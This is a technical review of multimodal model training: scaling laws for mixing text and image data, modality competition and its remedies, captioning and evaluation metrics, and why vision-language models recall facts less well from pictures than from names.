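Liew and colleagues trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, each with a SigLIP 2 encoder, on web text and captioned images. They wanted to know whether a developer with a fixed stock of both should mix them throughout or begin with text. Their formula for the loss on captions comes down to

$$L_{\text{caption}}=L_0+A\,(C+wT)^{-\alpha}-S$$

$C$ is the number of captioned-image tokens the model has trained on so far, and $T$ is the number of text tokens. The exchange rate $w$ is the number of caption tokens that one text token is worth for lowering the caption loss. It was 0.013, so text training barely helped with captions, and about 77 text tokens lowered the caption loss as much as one caption token. The rate in the other direction was 0.438, so a caption token lowered the text loss nearly half as much as a text token did. Web pages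 with images among the text behaved more like plain text, and each of their tokens was worth only about 0.18 caption tokens for the caption loss.

The order of training doesn't affect the middle term, because $C$ and $T$ reach the same totals in the end. Only the shift $S$ depends on it. This is a bonus for the kind of data that dominates the later part of training, and in the formula for the text loss it appears as a penalty instead. It grows with the captions' share $R$ of the mixed phase, in proportion to

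$$\rho(R)=\frac{kR}{kR+1-R}$$

For captions, $k$ is 1.95, so a mix with 45% captions already gives 0.61 of the full bonus. For text, $k$ is 0.105, so the penalty is 0.08 of its full size at 45% captions and 0.27 at 78%. Above roughly 82% captions, the text loss rises steeply and the formula no longer describes it. Late mixing concentrates the same captions in a shorter phase, which raises $R$, so it should lower the caption loss and raise the text loss.

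Liew and colleagues tested this with a budget of 56 billion tokens and models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters. The two rightmost columns give accuracy on MME and GQA, two benchmarks of questions about images.

| Model | Training schedule | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | Mixed from the start, 45% captions | 1.149 | 3.410 | 67.0% | 41.0% |
| 300M | Text for the first 43%, then 78% captions | 1.049 | 3.534 | 68.8% | 39.7% |
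| 300M | All the text first, then only captions | 0.990 | 6.314 | 67.7% | 38.7% |
| 1B | Mixed from the start, 45% captions | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| 1B | Text for the first 43%, then 78% captions | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| 1B | All the text first, then only captions | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

The losses changed as predicted. A final phase without any text ruins the model's language, so the middle schedule is the more realistic form of late mixing. Compared with mixing from the start, it lowered the caption loss by 0.100 in the smaller model and 0.063 in the larger one, but raised the text loss by 0.125 and 0.133, respectively.

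According to the fitted law, the image advantage of late mixing shrinks as one over the square root of model size, while the harm to text stays constant. When model size quadrupled, the difference in caption loss between the most extreme schedules fell from 0.159 to 0.095, a drop of 40% rather than the 50% the law predicts. If the law held up to 100 billion parameters, the advantage would be a tenth of what it is at 1 billion. Early mixing should therefore be the better choice for larger models, but nobody has tested the law at that size.

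The lower caption loss also did not lead to better answers about images. Scores on GQA and MME did not consistently improve as caption loss fell, and on GQA the later schedules did worse in the small model and slightly better in the large one. Models at this stage of training cannot follow instructions, so Liew and colleagues turned each question and its possible answers into statements and checked which statement the model gave the highest probability. Their version of MME has 2,316 statements, so chance alone can move a score by about a point, which could hide small effects. Liew and colleagues also suggest that because answering questions requires both language and vision, a gain in one may not make up for a loss in the other.

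This would also explain an apparent conflict with Han and colleagues, who held image data at 50 billion tokens, added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and saw scores rise on every group of image benchmarks. Text data can do almost nothing to help a model predict captions and still help it answer questions about pictures.

Han and colleagues also tested when to introduce images. They trained 2.3-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, starting with 0 to 800 billion tokens of text alone and then switching to an equal mix of text and image data. Most image scores were lower when images were introduced later. But a later start also meant less image data, as little as 100 billion tokens instead of 500 billion, so the scores do not isolate the effect of timing. In another experiment, every model received the same 200 billion tokens after its text-only phase. The share of attention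 on image tokens was smaller in models with longer text-only phases. This is better evidence that the order itself matters, although attention share does not measure answer quality.

### Training from scratch, and the limits of both studies

Wu and colleagues (July 2026) studied early mixing without a pretrained encoder. Their models had 71 million to 3 billion active parameters and trained on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion tokens of image data. With three image tokens for every ten text tokens, a mixed model needed 16.9% more computation to match the text loss of a model trained only on text, less than the 30% that simply adding the image data would require. Based on their figures, one image-data token replaced roughly 0.4 to 0.5 text tokens, close to the 0.438 that Liew and colleagues found for captions.

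Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed when the models also trained on images. The models trained on both text and images did better than the text-only ones on written questions about mazes and maps, with no picture, and their lead grew with model size. The larger models also learned from examples in the prompt. The largest scored 2.43 percentage points higher on image benchmarks with three worked examples than with none, while the smallest did not improve.

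Both studies found that mixing modalities from the start does little harm to text performance, but only Liew and colleagues compared training schedules. Wu and colleagues did not train any model on text first, so their results cannot show that early mixing beats late mixing. They also used training loss in place of loss on unseen data, and their 16.9% figure assumes that the developer can change the model's size as well. Liew and colleagues used an encoder that had already learned to process images, which may be why their captions needed so little help from text. They tested the schedules at only two sizes, and they warn that their fitted numbers depend on the data and may not transfer to other training runs. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, roughly ten times as many as the largest model in either study.

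Neither study includes audio. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted one law to mixtures of text, images and audio, using six model sizes from 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The law allows one modality to benefit another more than it benefits in return, and it accounts for repeated data becoming less useful.

Most of these laws also do not account for whether the data come in matched pairs. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that existing laws cannot represent synergy. A law with one term for the amount of text and another for the number of images predicts the same loss whether or not each caption belongs to its photograph, much as $f(a)+g(b)$ cannot represent the exclusive-or. The proposed replacement sums four loss curves, one each for redundancy, the two kinds of uniqueness, and synergy. It fitted better than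 the older laws with an added pairing term, even when all the data were paired. A developer can use it to decide how many matched pairs to buy when they cost more than separate texts and images.

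## Modality competition: why joint training can neglect one input

A network trained on two modalities together often learns one at the expense of the other, which researchers call modality competition. It sometimes ends up less accurate than a network trained on the better modality alone, even though it could match that network by setting the weights on the other modality to zero.

### Joint networks that lose to a single input

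Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, gave an early demonstration with Kinetics, a set of about 240,000 training clips showing 400 human actions. They used three inputs: the video frames, the sound, and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Each input had its own encoder, and the network concatenated the encoders' outputs shortly before the final classification. (Papers on modality competition usually call this late fusion, a name the 2017 survey reserved for combining decisions.)

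| Inputs | Joint network | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Flow and sound | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (frames) |

The joint networks did better than the single-input ones on the training clips but worse on new clips, so they were overfitting, or learning patterns that hold only in the training data. A network for frames and sound has nearly twice as many parameters as one for frames alone, which makes overfitting easier. But the usual remedies hardly helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 72.9% accuracy, and training the encoders separately first gave 71.7%.

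Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the different rates at which modalities overfit. They measure this by comparing two moments in training:

$$\text{OGR}=\left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

Here $O$ is the gap between the loss on held-out clips and the loss on training clips, and $\Delta G$ is the improvement in the held-out loss. Suppose the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while the held-out loss falls from 2.1 to 1.9. The gap grows by 0.3 and the held-out loss improves by 0.2, so the ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. On Kinetics, the sound network overfitted most and the frame network least, so no single training schedule suited both.

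Joint training often beats training on a single input, however. On a set of sound events, Wang and colleagues' joint network scored 36.5, against 29.1 for sound alone. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared joint and single-input networks on seven datasets, and joint training lost only on CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset in which the words dominate (79.0% against 80.6% for text alone). The result also depends on the training set-up. On CREMA-D, 7,442 short clips of actors expressing six emotions, *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported 51.7% for joint training and 52.5% for sound alone. On the same dataset, Xu and colleagues got 65.5% for joint training and 59.4% for sound alone.

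A jointly trained network can also have the best overall accuracy and still have poorly trained encoders. Researchers check this by freezing an encoder and training a new classifier on its outputs. In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) ran this test on VGG-Sound, a set of clips labeled by the sound they contain. The image encoder from joint training reached 15.6% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for one trained alone, while the sound encoder's accuracy was less than two percentage points lower. On a dataset of human actions, the optical flow encoder reached 75.0% when trained alone and 48.1% when trained jointly.

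### How one input weakens the other's training signal

Peng and colleagues trace this to the way the two branches share a loss. Let the sound branch produce scores $s^a$ and the image branch scores $s^v$, one for each class, and let the network add them. With the usual loss, the gradient for the score of the right class $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial (s^a_y+s^v_y)}=P(y)-1$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the whole network gives the right answer. Each branch multiplies this one number by factors of its own to work out its update, so the two branches affect each other's training only through $P(y)$.

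With two classes, an untrained network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and the error signal has size 0.5. Suppose the sound branch learns quickly and raises the probability to 0.95. The signal falls to 0.05 for both branches, so the image branch gets updates a tenth as large as before, although it has learned nothing yet. If it were training alone, its signal would still be 0.5.

Clips that the sound branch gets wrong still produce a strong signal. If the sound branch gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05, the signal is 0.95, and the image branch could learn from that clip. But a large network can also fit such clips by memorising their sound. Du and colleagues argue that joint training reaches zero training error using the easiest patterns to learn, after which learning the harder ones, which would have helped on new data, can't reduce that error any further.

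### A theory of which modality wins

In 2021, Yu Huang analyzed when using several modalities works better than using one, assuming that training finds the best fit. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead follows the training of a simple network step by step.

One theoretical analysis assumes that every class has a characteristic feature in each modality and that most examples show it strongly. In a small share $\mu_r$ of examples, the feature in modality $r$ is too weak to identify the class. Each modality has a one-layer encoder with small random starting weights, the network adds the encoders' outputs, and training uses gradient descent.

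Under these assumptions, a network with one modality learns all the class features, and its error on new data is about $\mu_r$. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but for each class it learns the feature of only one modality. Let $p_r$ be the probability that modality $r$ wins. The joint network's error is then about

$$p_1\mu_1+p_2\mu_2$$

Since $p_1$ and $p_2$ sum to about 1, the joint error is a weighted average of the two single-modality errors and cannot be lower than the smaller one. If 1% of examples are weak in one modality and 3% in the other, and the better modality wins 70% of the time, the joint error is 1.6%, compared with 1% for the better modality alone.

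Chance differences in the starting weights can decide the winner. Early in training, the strength $\Gamma$ with which an encoder responds to a class feature grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1}\approx\Gamma_t+\eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1},\qquad q\ge3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on how strong the feature is in the data. With $q=3$, growth is proportional to the square of the current strength, so small leads widen quickly. If two encoders start at 0.010 and 0.011 and $A$ is the same for both, the second reaches 1 when the first is still at about 0.10. By then the loss is falling, the shared error signal is fading, and the slower encoder stays near its starting point. Huang and colleagues prove that even a modality with much weaker features keeps a real chance of winning.

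The theory does not cover synergy between modalities, because its network only adds the encoders' outputs and each modality is nearly sufficient by itself. It also does not cover pretrained encoders, which Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude.

Experiments suggest that which input a network favours depends more on how quickly it learns from each than on the kind of modality. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, trained networks many times with different learning rates and starting weights. When the two inputs were copies of the same images, the networks favoured neither copy on average. With two different inputs, they consistently favoured one, which Wu and colleagues attribute to that input being faster to learn from. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) reports competition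 in every setting it covers, with no clear link between its strength and the type of modality.

### Collapse, interference and imbalance

Liang separates three problems that are often called "modality competition". One is modality collapse, in which a model uses the dominant input and ignores the other. Wu and colleagues observed it in a network that recognises hand gestures from colour video and depth images. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when they cut it off from the depth information, but the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour information.

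In modality interference, a model uses its second input but the input misleads it. Liang also lists "competition" as a name for this, using the word more narrowly than Huang does. Wu and colleagues demonstrated interference with handwritten digits. Each example had a grey image and a coloured one, and the colour indicated the digit in the training data but hardly at all in the test data. A network given only the grey images got 99.1% right, while a network given both images got 45.3%.

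Modality imbalance means that a network overfits and generalises at different rates on different inputs, as it does with sound and frames on Kinetics. Imbalance can lead to collapse, but an imbalanced network can still use both inputs. Rebalancing also has limits when the problem is interference. On the coloured digits, a method that speeds up learning from the neglected input raised accuracy to 91.0%, still well below the accuracy reached with the grey images alone.

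### Remedies and how much they help

One remedy gives each modality a separate loss. If the image branch has its own classifier, its error signal stays at 0.5 until the images themselves lead to the right answer, however good the sound is. Wang and colleagues add such classifiers and weight the losses:

$$L=\sum_i w_iL_i,\qquad w_i\propto\frac{G_i}{O_i^2}$$

Gradient-Blending gives each input and the joint classifier a separate loss, and weights each loss by how well it generalises and how much it overfits. An input that generalises as well as another but overfits twice as much gets a quarter of the weight. On Kinetics, the weights were 0.63 for the frames, 0.014 for the sound and 0.356 for the joint classifier. The method reached 74.7% accuracy, or 75.8% when the weights were recomputed during training, compared with 72.6% for frames alone. Separate losses with equal weights reached only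 70.8%, which was worse than frames alone.

Peng and colleagues change the gradients rather than the loss. At each step, they compare the average probability that each branch assigns to the right answer. If this is 0.8 for sound and 0.4 for images, the ratio $\rho$ is 2, and they multiply the sound encoder's gradient by $1-\tanh(\alpha\rho)$, which is 0.24 for $\alpha=0.5$. They don't scale the image encoder's gradient, but the shared error signal stays large for longer because the sound branch learns more slowly. On CREMA-D, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 59.0%, and to 61.9% when they also added random noise to the gradients. However, the noise alone gave 60.2%, so it may explain much of the gain.

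Dropping one input at random works for a related reason. On a training step without sound, the probability of the right answer falls towards 0.5, and the image branch gets a full training signal. This method scored 53.3–54.4% on CREMA-D in Peng and colleagues' comparison. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) extends their work and drops features of whichever modality is currently stronger.

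Another approach trains the branches separately first. Du and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks gave 86.8% on the set of human actions, compared with 82.3% for joint training and 84.0% for gradient modulation. But averaging can't use synergy, and it reached only 46.1% on VGG-Sound. On that dataset, they trained the joint network to imitate the features of the separate encoders as well as to predict the answer, which raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 53.5%. They choose imitation over averaging when a linear classifier trained on the frozen separate encoders beats the average.

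These figures come from different set-ups, so Xu and colleagues ran 17 remedies under the same conditions. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a selection of them. Kinetics-Sounds contains 31 of the Kinetics actions that viewers can recognise by sight or sound.

| Method | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGG-Sound | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 59.4 | 55.1 | 41.3 | 80.6 |
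| Plain joint training | 65.5 | 65.6 | 48.1 | 79.0 |
| Gradient modulation | 67.8 | 67.0 | 48.3 | 80.5 |
| Dropping features of the stronger input | 68.8 | 66.9 | 49.1 | 80.0 |
| Gradient-Blending | 71.6 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 79.6 |
| Imitating separately trained encoders | 67.5 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 80.7 |
| MMPareto | 80.0 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 81.2 |

MMPareto adds separate losses and adjusts each update so that it helps every loss. It beat plain joint training by 14.5 points on CREMA-D but by only 1.3 on VGG-Sound. Gradient modulation gained 2.3 points on CREMA-D, far less than the 10.2 that Peng and colleagues reported. *AIM* (2025) reports a gain of 13.85 points over joint training on CREMA-D, and *MILES* (2025), which schedules a separate learning rate for each modality, reports 75.1% against a baseline of 62.6%. But the accuracy of plain joint training on CREMA-D differs by 13.8 points between Peng's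 experiments and Xu's, and gains over a weak baseline are poor evidence of how good a method is.

Training should not aim for equal contributions from the modalities either. Xu and colleagues measured each input's contribution as the accuracy it adds, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added. Reducing a large imbalance improved accuracy up to a point. Reducing it further lowered accuracy, in some cases below that of plain joint training, because the network relied too little on the more informative input.

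### Models that start from a pretrained language model

Xu and colleagues noted in 2025 that these remedies were still limited to traditional networks and fairly small datasets. Today's assistants start from a language model that is very good at text, and usually from a pretrained image encoder too. Their training loss normally covers only the words of the output. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) attributes their imbalance to this loss combined with the strength of the language model. As with the two branches, if the preceding words already give the correct next word a probability of 0.95, little error signal remains to teach the model to use the picture.

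*The Cost of Language* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, in these models, the features of language tokens receive more than ten times the average gradient of image tokens. That alone does not prove harm, since most patches of a photograph may be irrelevant to a given question. *Pareto LoRA* (2026) provides stronger evidence of harm. Models that both interpret and generate images performed worse in both modalities when fine-tuned on the two together than when fine-tuned on one, and performance dropped more in vision than in text. Text dominated the gradients in three of four tasks, and the paper proposes rebalancing them, much as the earlier methods do.

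Papers in this area also use the same terms differently. *OPD-V* (2026) uses "modality imbalance" for a trained model's tendency to rely on text more than on the image. It measures this by attention, which is a weak guide to what an answer depends on.

It is less clear whether pretraining makes competition better or worse. In Wu and colleagues' gesture task, pretraining raised the plain joint network's accuracy from 79.8% to 83.2%, while rebalancing without pretraining reached only 80.2%. Adding rebalancing to pretraining gave 83.8%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. But both branches of that network were pretrained, whereas a language model starts far ahead in one modality. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that training on text first and adding other modalities later produces representations that miss synergistic information.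 Its experiments used pairs of similar images, such as stereo views, so its claim about language models is an extrapolation. In Liew and colleagues' scaling experiments, adding images late lowered the loss on captions. This does not directly support the claim, although caption loss is a poor measure of synergy.

Some developers change the architecture to keep the modalities from interfering. *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026) contrasts a backbone shared by text and images with a design that leaves image generation to a separate pretrained network. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) keeps one model but uses a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. The training data were 75% text, 12.5% images and 12.5% audio, and a bias during training steered each modality towards its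 own preferred experts. Image losses fell at all three model sizes, and most of the benefit remained after the bias was removed. In the middle-sized model, performance on text and audio got slightly worse.

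## Translation and co-learning: producing or teaching one modality from another

Translation and co-learning involve two modalities, but the finished model usually receives only one, whereas a model that fuses sound and images normally receives both. A translation model produces the same content in the other modality, such as a caption for a photograph. In co-learning, the other modality only helps with training.

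Translation and co-learning overlap. If a program writes captions for photographs and a developer trains an image encoder on the resulting pairs, the translation serves co-learning. Liang and colleagues list generation as one of two routes for co-learning, along with a shared representation space. Searching for the text nearest to a photograph can also be either one. It is translation if the candidates are captions, but Baltrušaitis and colleagues count it as co-learning if the candidates are category names and the search is used to recognise the object.

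### Copying a translation or generating one

The simplest captioning program searches a collection of captioned photographs for the one most similar to the new picture and copies its caption. Early text-to-speech systems similarly joined recorded snippets of speech. But similar pictures can need different captions, as when two kitchens look alike but only one has a birthday cake in it. Other programs compare the picture directly with the captions in a coordinated space. According to Baltrušaitis and colleagues, this tends to work better and can also find pictures from sentences, but learning the space usually takes many matched pairs of pictures and captions. Others joined phrases from several retrieved captions. All of these programs have to store and search the whole collection, and simple copying fails when the collection has no similar scene.

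Generative methods produce a new output instead. Early ones detected objects and actions and put the words for them into a template. The resulting sentences were grammatical but formulaic, and every concept required a separate detector. Encoder-decoder networks replaced these systems. They write the caption word by word from the encoder's vectors. Today's assistants still work this way, writing a caption when asked to describe an image.

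In 2017 pictures generated from text were still far from photorealistic. Many later image generators use diffusion. During training, a program mixes each image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon$$

Here $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. A network receives the noisy image and an encoding of the caption, and learns to predict the noise. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, $a$ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can recover the pixel as (0.34 + 0.30)/0.8 = 0.8. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of many steps, using the caption in every prediction. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same caption. Other generators, such as Chameleon,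 predict image tokens one at a time.

Speech generation has moved in a similar direction. The survey by Baltrušaitis and colleagues describes a network that modelled the raw sound wave and greatly improved synthetic speech. Many newer systems first compress sound into a short sequence of audio tokens, train a network to predict those tokens from text, and convert them back into a wave. Retrieval could still help when the survey was written. One network predicted the sound of a drumstick hitting objects in a silent video, and the best results came from using its prediction to find the closest real recording.

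### Why captions are hard to score

Baltrušaitis and colleagues report that Devlin and colleagues captioned new pictures by retrieving the most similar training photographs, pooling their captions and choosing the one that agreed best with the rest. This method performed about as well as early networks that wrote their own captions, which suggested that the networks might be memorising training captions instead of learning to interpret scenes. The automatic scores may also partly explain the result, because they reward words shared with the reference captions, and a caption chosen for its agreement with other people's captions is likely to share many of them.

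Suppose the reference caption is "a man rides a brown horse on the beach". The caption "a man rides a brown dog on the beach" names the wrong animal, but eight of its nine words match the reference, so its word-overlap score is 0.89. "Someone on horseback by the sea" is correct but scores only 0.33, because just two of its six words, "on" and "the", match. BLEU, a score from machine translation, also counts matching runs of words, but it has the same weakness. More reference captions help, because one of them may mention horseback, but few datasets have many. One early proposal was to test whether a system ranks the right caption above others, which avoids comparing wordings but doesn't test whether the system can write a caption.

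The scoring rule affects measured accuracy even for one-line answers. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers in several ways. On one set of questions, models got 84.7% right when an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, but 52.9% when the two had to match exactly.

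### Model judges, question checks and human votes

Researchers now often have a language model decide whether an answer means the same as the reference. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, compared such a judge's scores with human scores and found strong agreement, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and larger disagreements count more. But the judge had a reference answer for every question and did not need to interpret a picture. A judge that grades a free description of a photograph has to recognise what the photograph shows, and may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

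Question-based checks test whether a generated picture matches its prompt one detail at a time. For the prompt "two red apples on a blue plate", a program generates questions such as "How many apples are there?" and "Is the plate blue?", and a vision model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. The individual answers show which parts of the prompt the generator got wrong, but the checker's errors accumulate. If it answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers five questions correctly only 59% of the time. A comparable check for synthetic speech runs a speech recogniser on it and counts the wrong words, though a flat voice can still pass.

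Human preference remains the reference for qualities such as naturalness. Listeners rate synthetic speech on a scale, or people compare two outputs and choose one. Some leaderboards convert the choices into ratings, so that the chance of output A beating output B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead in such a rating corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The rating measures what people like, so a voter may prefer the prettier picture even if it has the wrong number of apples. Baltrušaitis and colleagues also warn in their survey that user studies need care to avoid biases related to fluency, age, gender and culture. For short answers with a reference, model judges have largely overcome the survey's objection to word-overlap metrics. For pictures, long captions and speech, each evaluation method covers only part of what people care about.

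### Learning from paired, unpaired and bridged data

Baltrušaitis and colleagues sort co-learning by how the two modalities' data are connected. In paired data, both modalities describe the same item, as when a video has sound. Co-training uses a small labelled set to train a weak classifier for each modality, then uses each classifier to label data for the other. If the sound classifier is confident that an unlabelled clip contains "ba", the clip becomes a training example for the lip classifier. The original work on co-training used the text of web pages and the links pointing to them. Confident mistakes also become training labels, so some versions discard examples on which the classifiers disagree.

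Paired data can also improve a representation directly. One study used measurements of the lips, tongue and jaw to find features of sound that correlate with them, and the speech recogniser then used only the sound. The method needs the measuring equipment for a limited set of speakers, not for every user.

Unpaired data share only categories or concepts, so text about zebras and photographs of zebras can come from different collections. DeViSE, for example, aligned an image network with word vectors learned separately. This made its mistakes more sensible, since it confused objects with others of a similar category. Learning word meanings from pictures or sounds as well as text has helped programs distinguish metaphors from literal language, and researchers have also tried using smells to learn the meanings of words associated with them.

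Bridged data connect two modalities or languages through something they share. If one collection has photographs with English captions and another has photographs with German captions, a model can coordinate each language with the images. English and German sentences that describe similar pictures then lie close together, even though no example paired the two languages.

### Recognising a category without examples

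Zero-shot recognition identifies a category for which the system has had no labelled examples. Suppose a system has trained on pictures of horses and zebras but never on okapis, striped-legged relatives of the giraffe. A language model trained on ordinary text has a vector for each of the three words, and an image network learns from the horse and zebra pictures to map images into the same space. In a toy space with two dimensions, let "horse" be (1, 0), "zebra" (0, 1) and "okapi" (0.6, 0.8), and let a new picture land at (0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1, so the dot product of the picture with each word is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.80 for horse, 0.60 for zebra and 0.96 for okapi. The system chooses the word with the highest cosine, "okapi".

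The program can do this because text relates the okapi to animals the program was trained on. If text seldom describes what a category looks like, its word vector gives little help. Networks also tend to map pictures of unfamiliar categories near the categories they trained on, so one early system first decided whether a picture belonged to a known category, and looked for the nearest unfamiliar word only if it did not.

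CLIP also picks the nearest name, but it is "zero-shot" in a weaker sense. Its training images and captions from the web may well include okapis, so the term means only that nobody trained it on labelled examples for the task. Users can add a category by writing one more line of text, without collecting new photographs.

### Whether knowledge from text is available from a picture

An assistant's language model learns most of its facts from text. If co-learning worked fully, the assistant could use those facts whether a question names the subject or shows it. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues tested this in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024), using 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They asked each model factual questions only about subjects it had identified correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% correctly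 when the question named the subject and 27.6% when it showed a picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. When shown a picture of someone and asked for that person's spouse, models often named the person in the picture.

Ashok and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly by keeping a question only if the model identified the picture, answered correctly when given both picture and name, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless image. Seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families then averaged 84.7% when the question named the subject and 42.1% when only the picture identified it. Even on "the digit in the image + 17", the models were correct 31.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% when the question gave the digit.

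*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, again only about subjects the model had identified. Eleven did worse when shown a picture of the subject than when given its name. The table shows a selection of the results, in percent. For the LLaVA, Pixtral and Qwen models, the "named" columns give results for the text-only language model underlying each system.

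| Model | Named | Shown | Named, reasoning first | Shown, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The gap varies greatly between models. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points while the much smaller Gemma lost none, so neither model size nor the mere presence of a picture explains it. Most of the gap disappeared in the larger models when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. A model that first writes "this is the Perito Moreno Glacier" can then answer a question about the name instead of the picture.

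### Why the picture comes too late

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the gap to the order of processing. Much of a language model's factual recall happens in its early layers, at the tokens that name the subject. In the LLaVA models, a simple classifier could identify the subject of a picture only from the middle layers onward, too late for those early layers to use. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, it could do so from the start. Cohen and colleagues found a similar delay by copying the model's internal states for an image of one subject into its processing of an image of another. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this changed which subject the model identified until about layer 20 of 32, so the identity reached the text tokens only around then, with few layers left to find a fact.

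To test causation, Venhoff and colleagues copied early-layer outputs from the text-only model, which had received the name, into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The timing therefore explains part of the loss, but the experiment does not account for most of it.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, proposed a reason for the delay. A word enters the language model as a raw vector, and the layers gradually add its meaning in context. An image token has already passed through an encoder, so its meaning is dense from the start, and the early layers mostly work on the text. In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, the image vectors hardly changed in the first ten layers. Shanbhag and colleagues then replaced the vectors in late layers with those from layers 2–4 and measured how far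 the predicted next words shifted, where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. The late layers could evidently use image vectors that the language model had barely processed, but they needed more fully processed text vectors.

They also replaced some image tokens with the nearest text tokens, and attention to those positions rose. Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the rise to the lower density of text tokens, but the replacement also changes other properties of the vectors, and the nearest word may not have the same meaning as the patch. The experiments used 100–200 samples and fairly small models, and did not involve retraining or test recall of facts. Density also can't be the whole cause of the recall gap, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also receives its images from an encoder through an adapter, lost only two points. Venhoff and colleagues suggest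 that its extensive multimodal training taught it to use the early layers.

### Recognition has become the larger obstacle

Studies from 2026 measured how often models fail at each stage, and their results differ. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on famous subjects and on plants and animals. In 13–21% of cases, a model recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. In 37–64%, it recognised the subject but failed even when given the name, which suggests that it lacked the fact. In 6–26%, it failed to recognise the subject.

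*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that reason before they answer, and found that 76.3% of their errors came from misidentifying the subject. Giving the models the subject's name corrected 84.9% of those errors, or roughly 65% of all errors. The difference from Vo and colleagues' results depends partly on how each study tested recognition. Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?", and a model passed if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones. The models tested by Min and colleagues had to produce the name themselves, which is much harder. Reasoning in words also lets a model write the name before it looks up the fact, which should reduce the timing problem and leave recognition as the main one.

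Min and colleagues also tested what helps a model recognise a subject. They took reasoning that had led to a wrong answer and inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. However, they had kept only details from which a language model could name the subject without the picture, so the inserted sentence largely gave the model what it would otherwise have had to find by looking. When they trained two models to mention such details on their own, accuracy rose by only about two points, from 32.6% to 34.5% in the smaller model.

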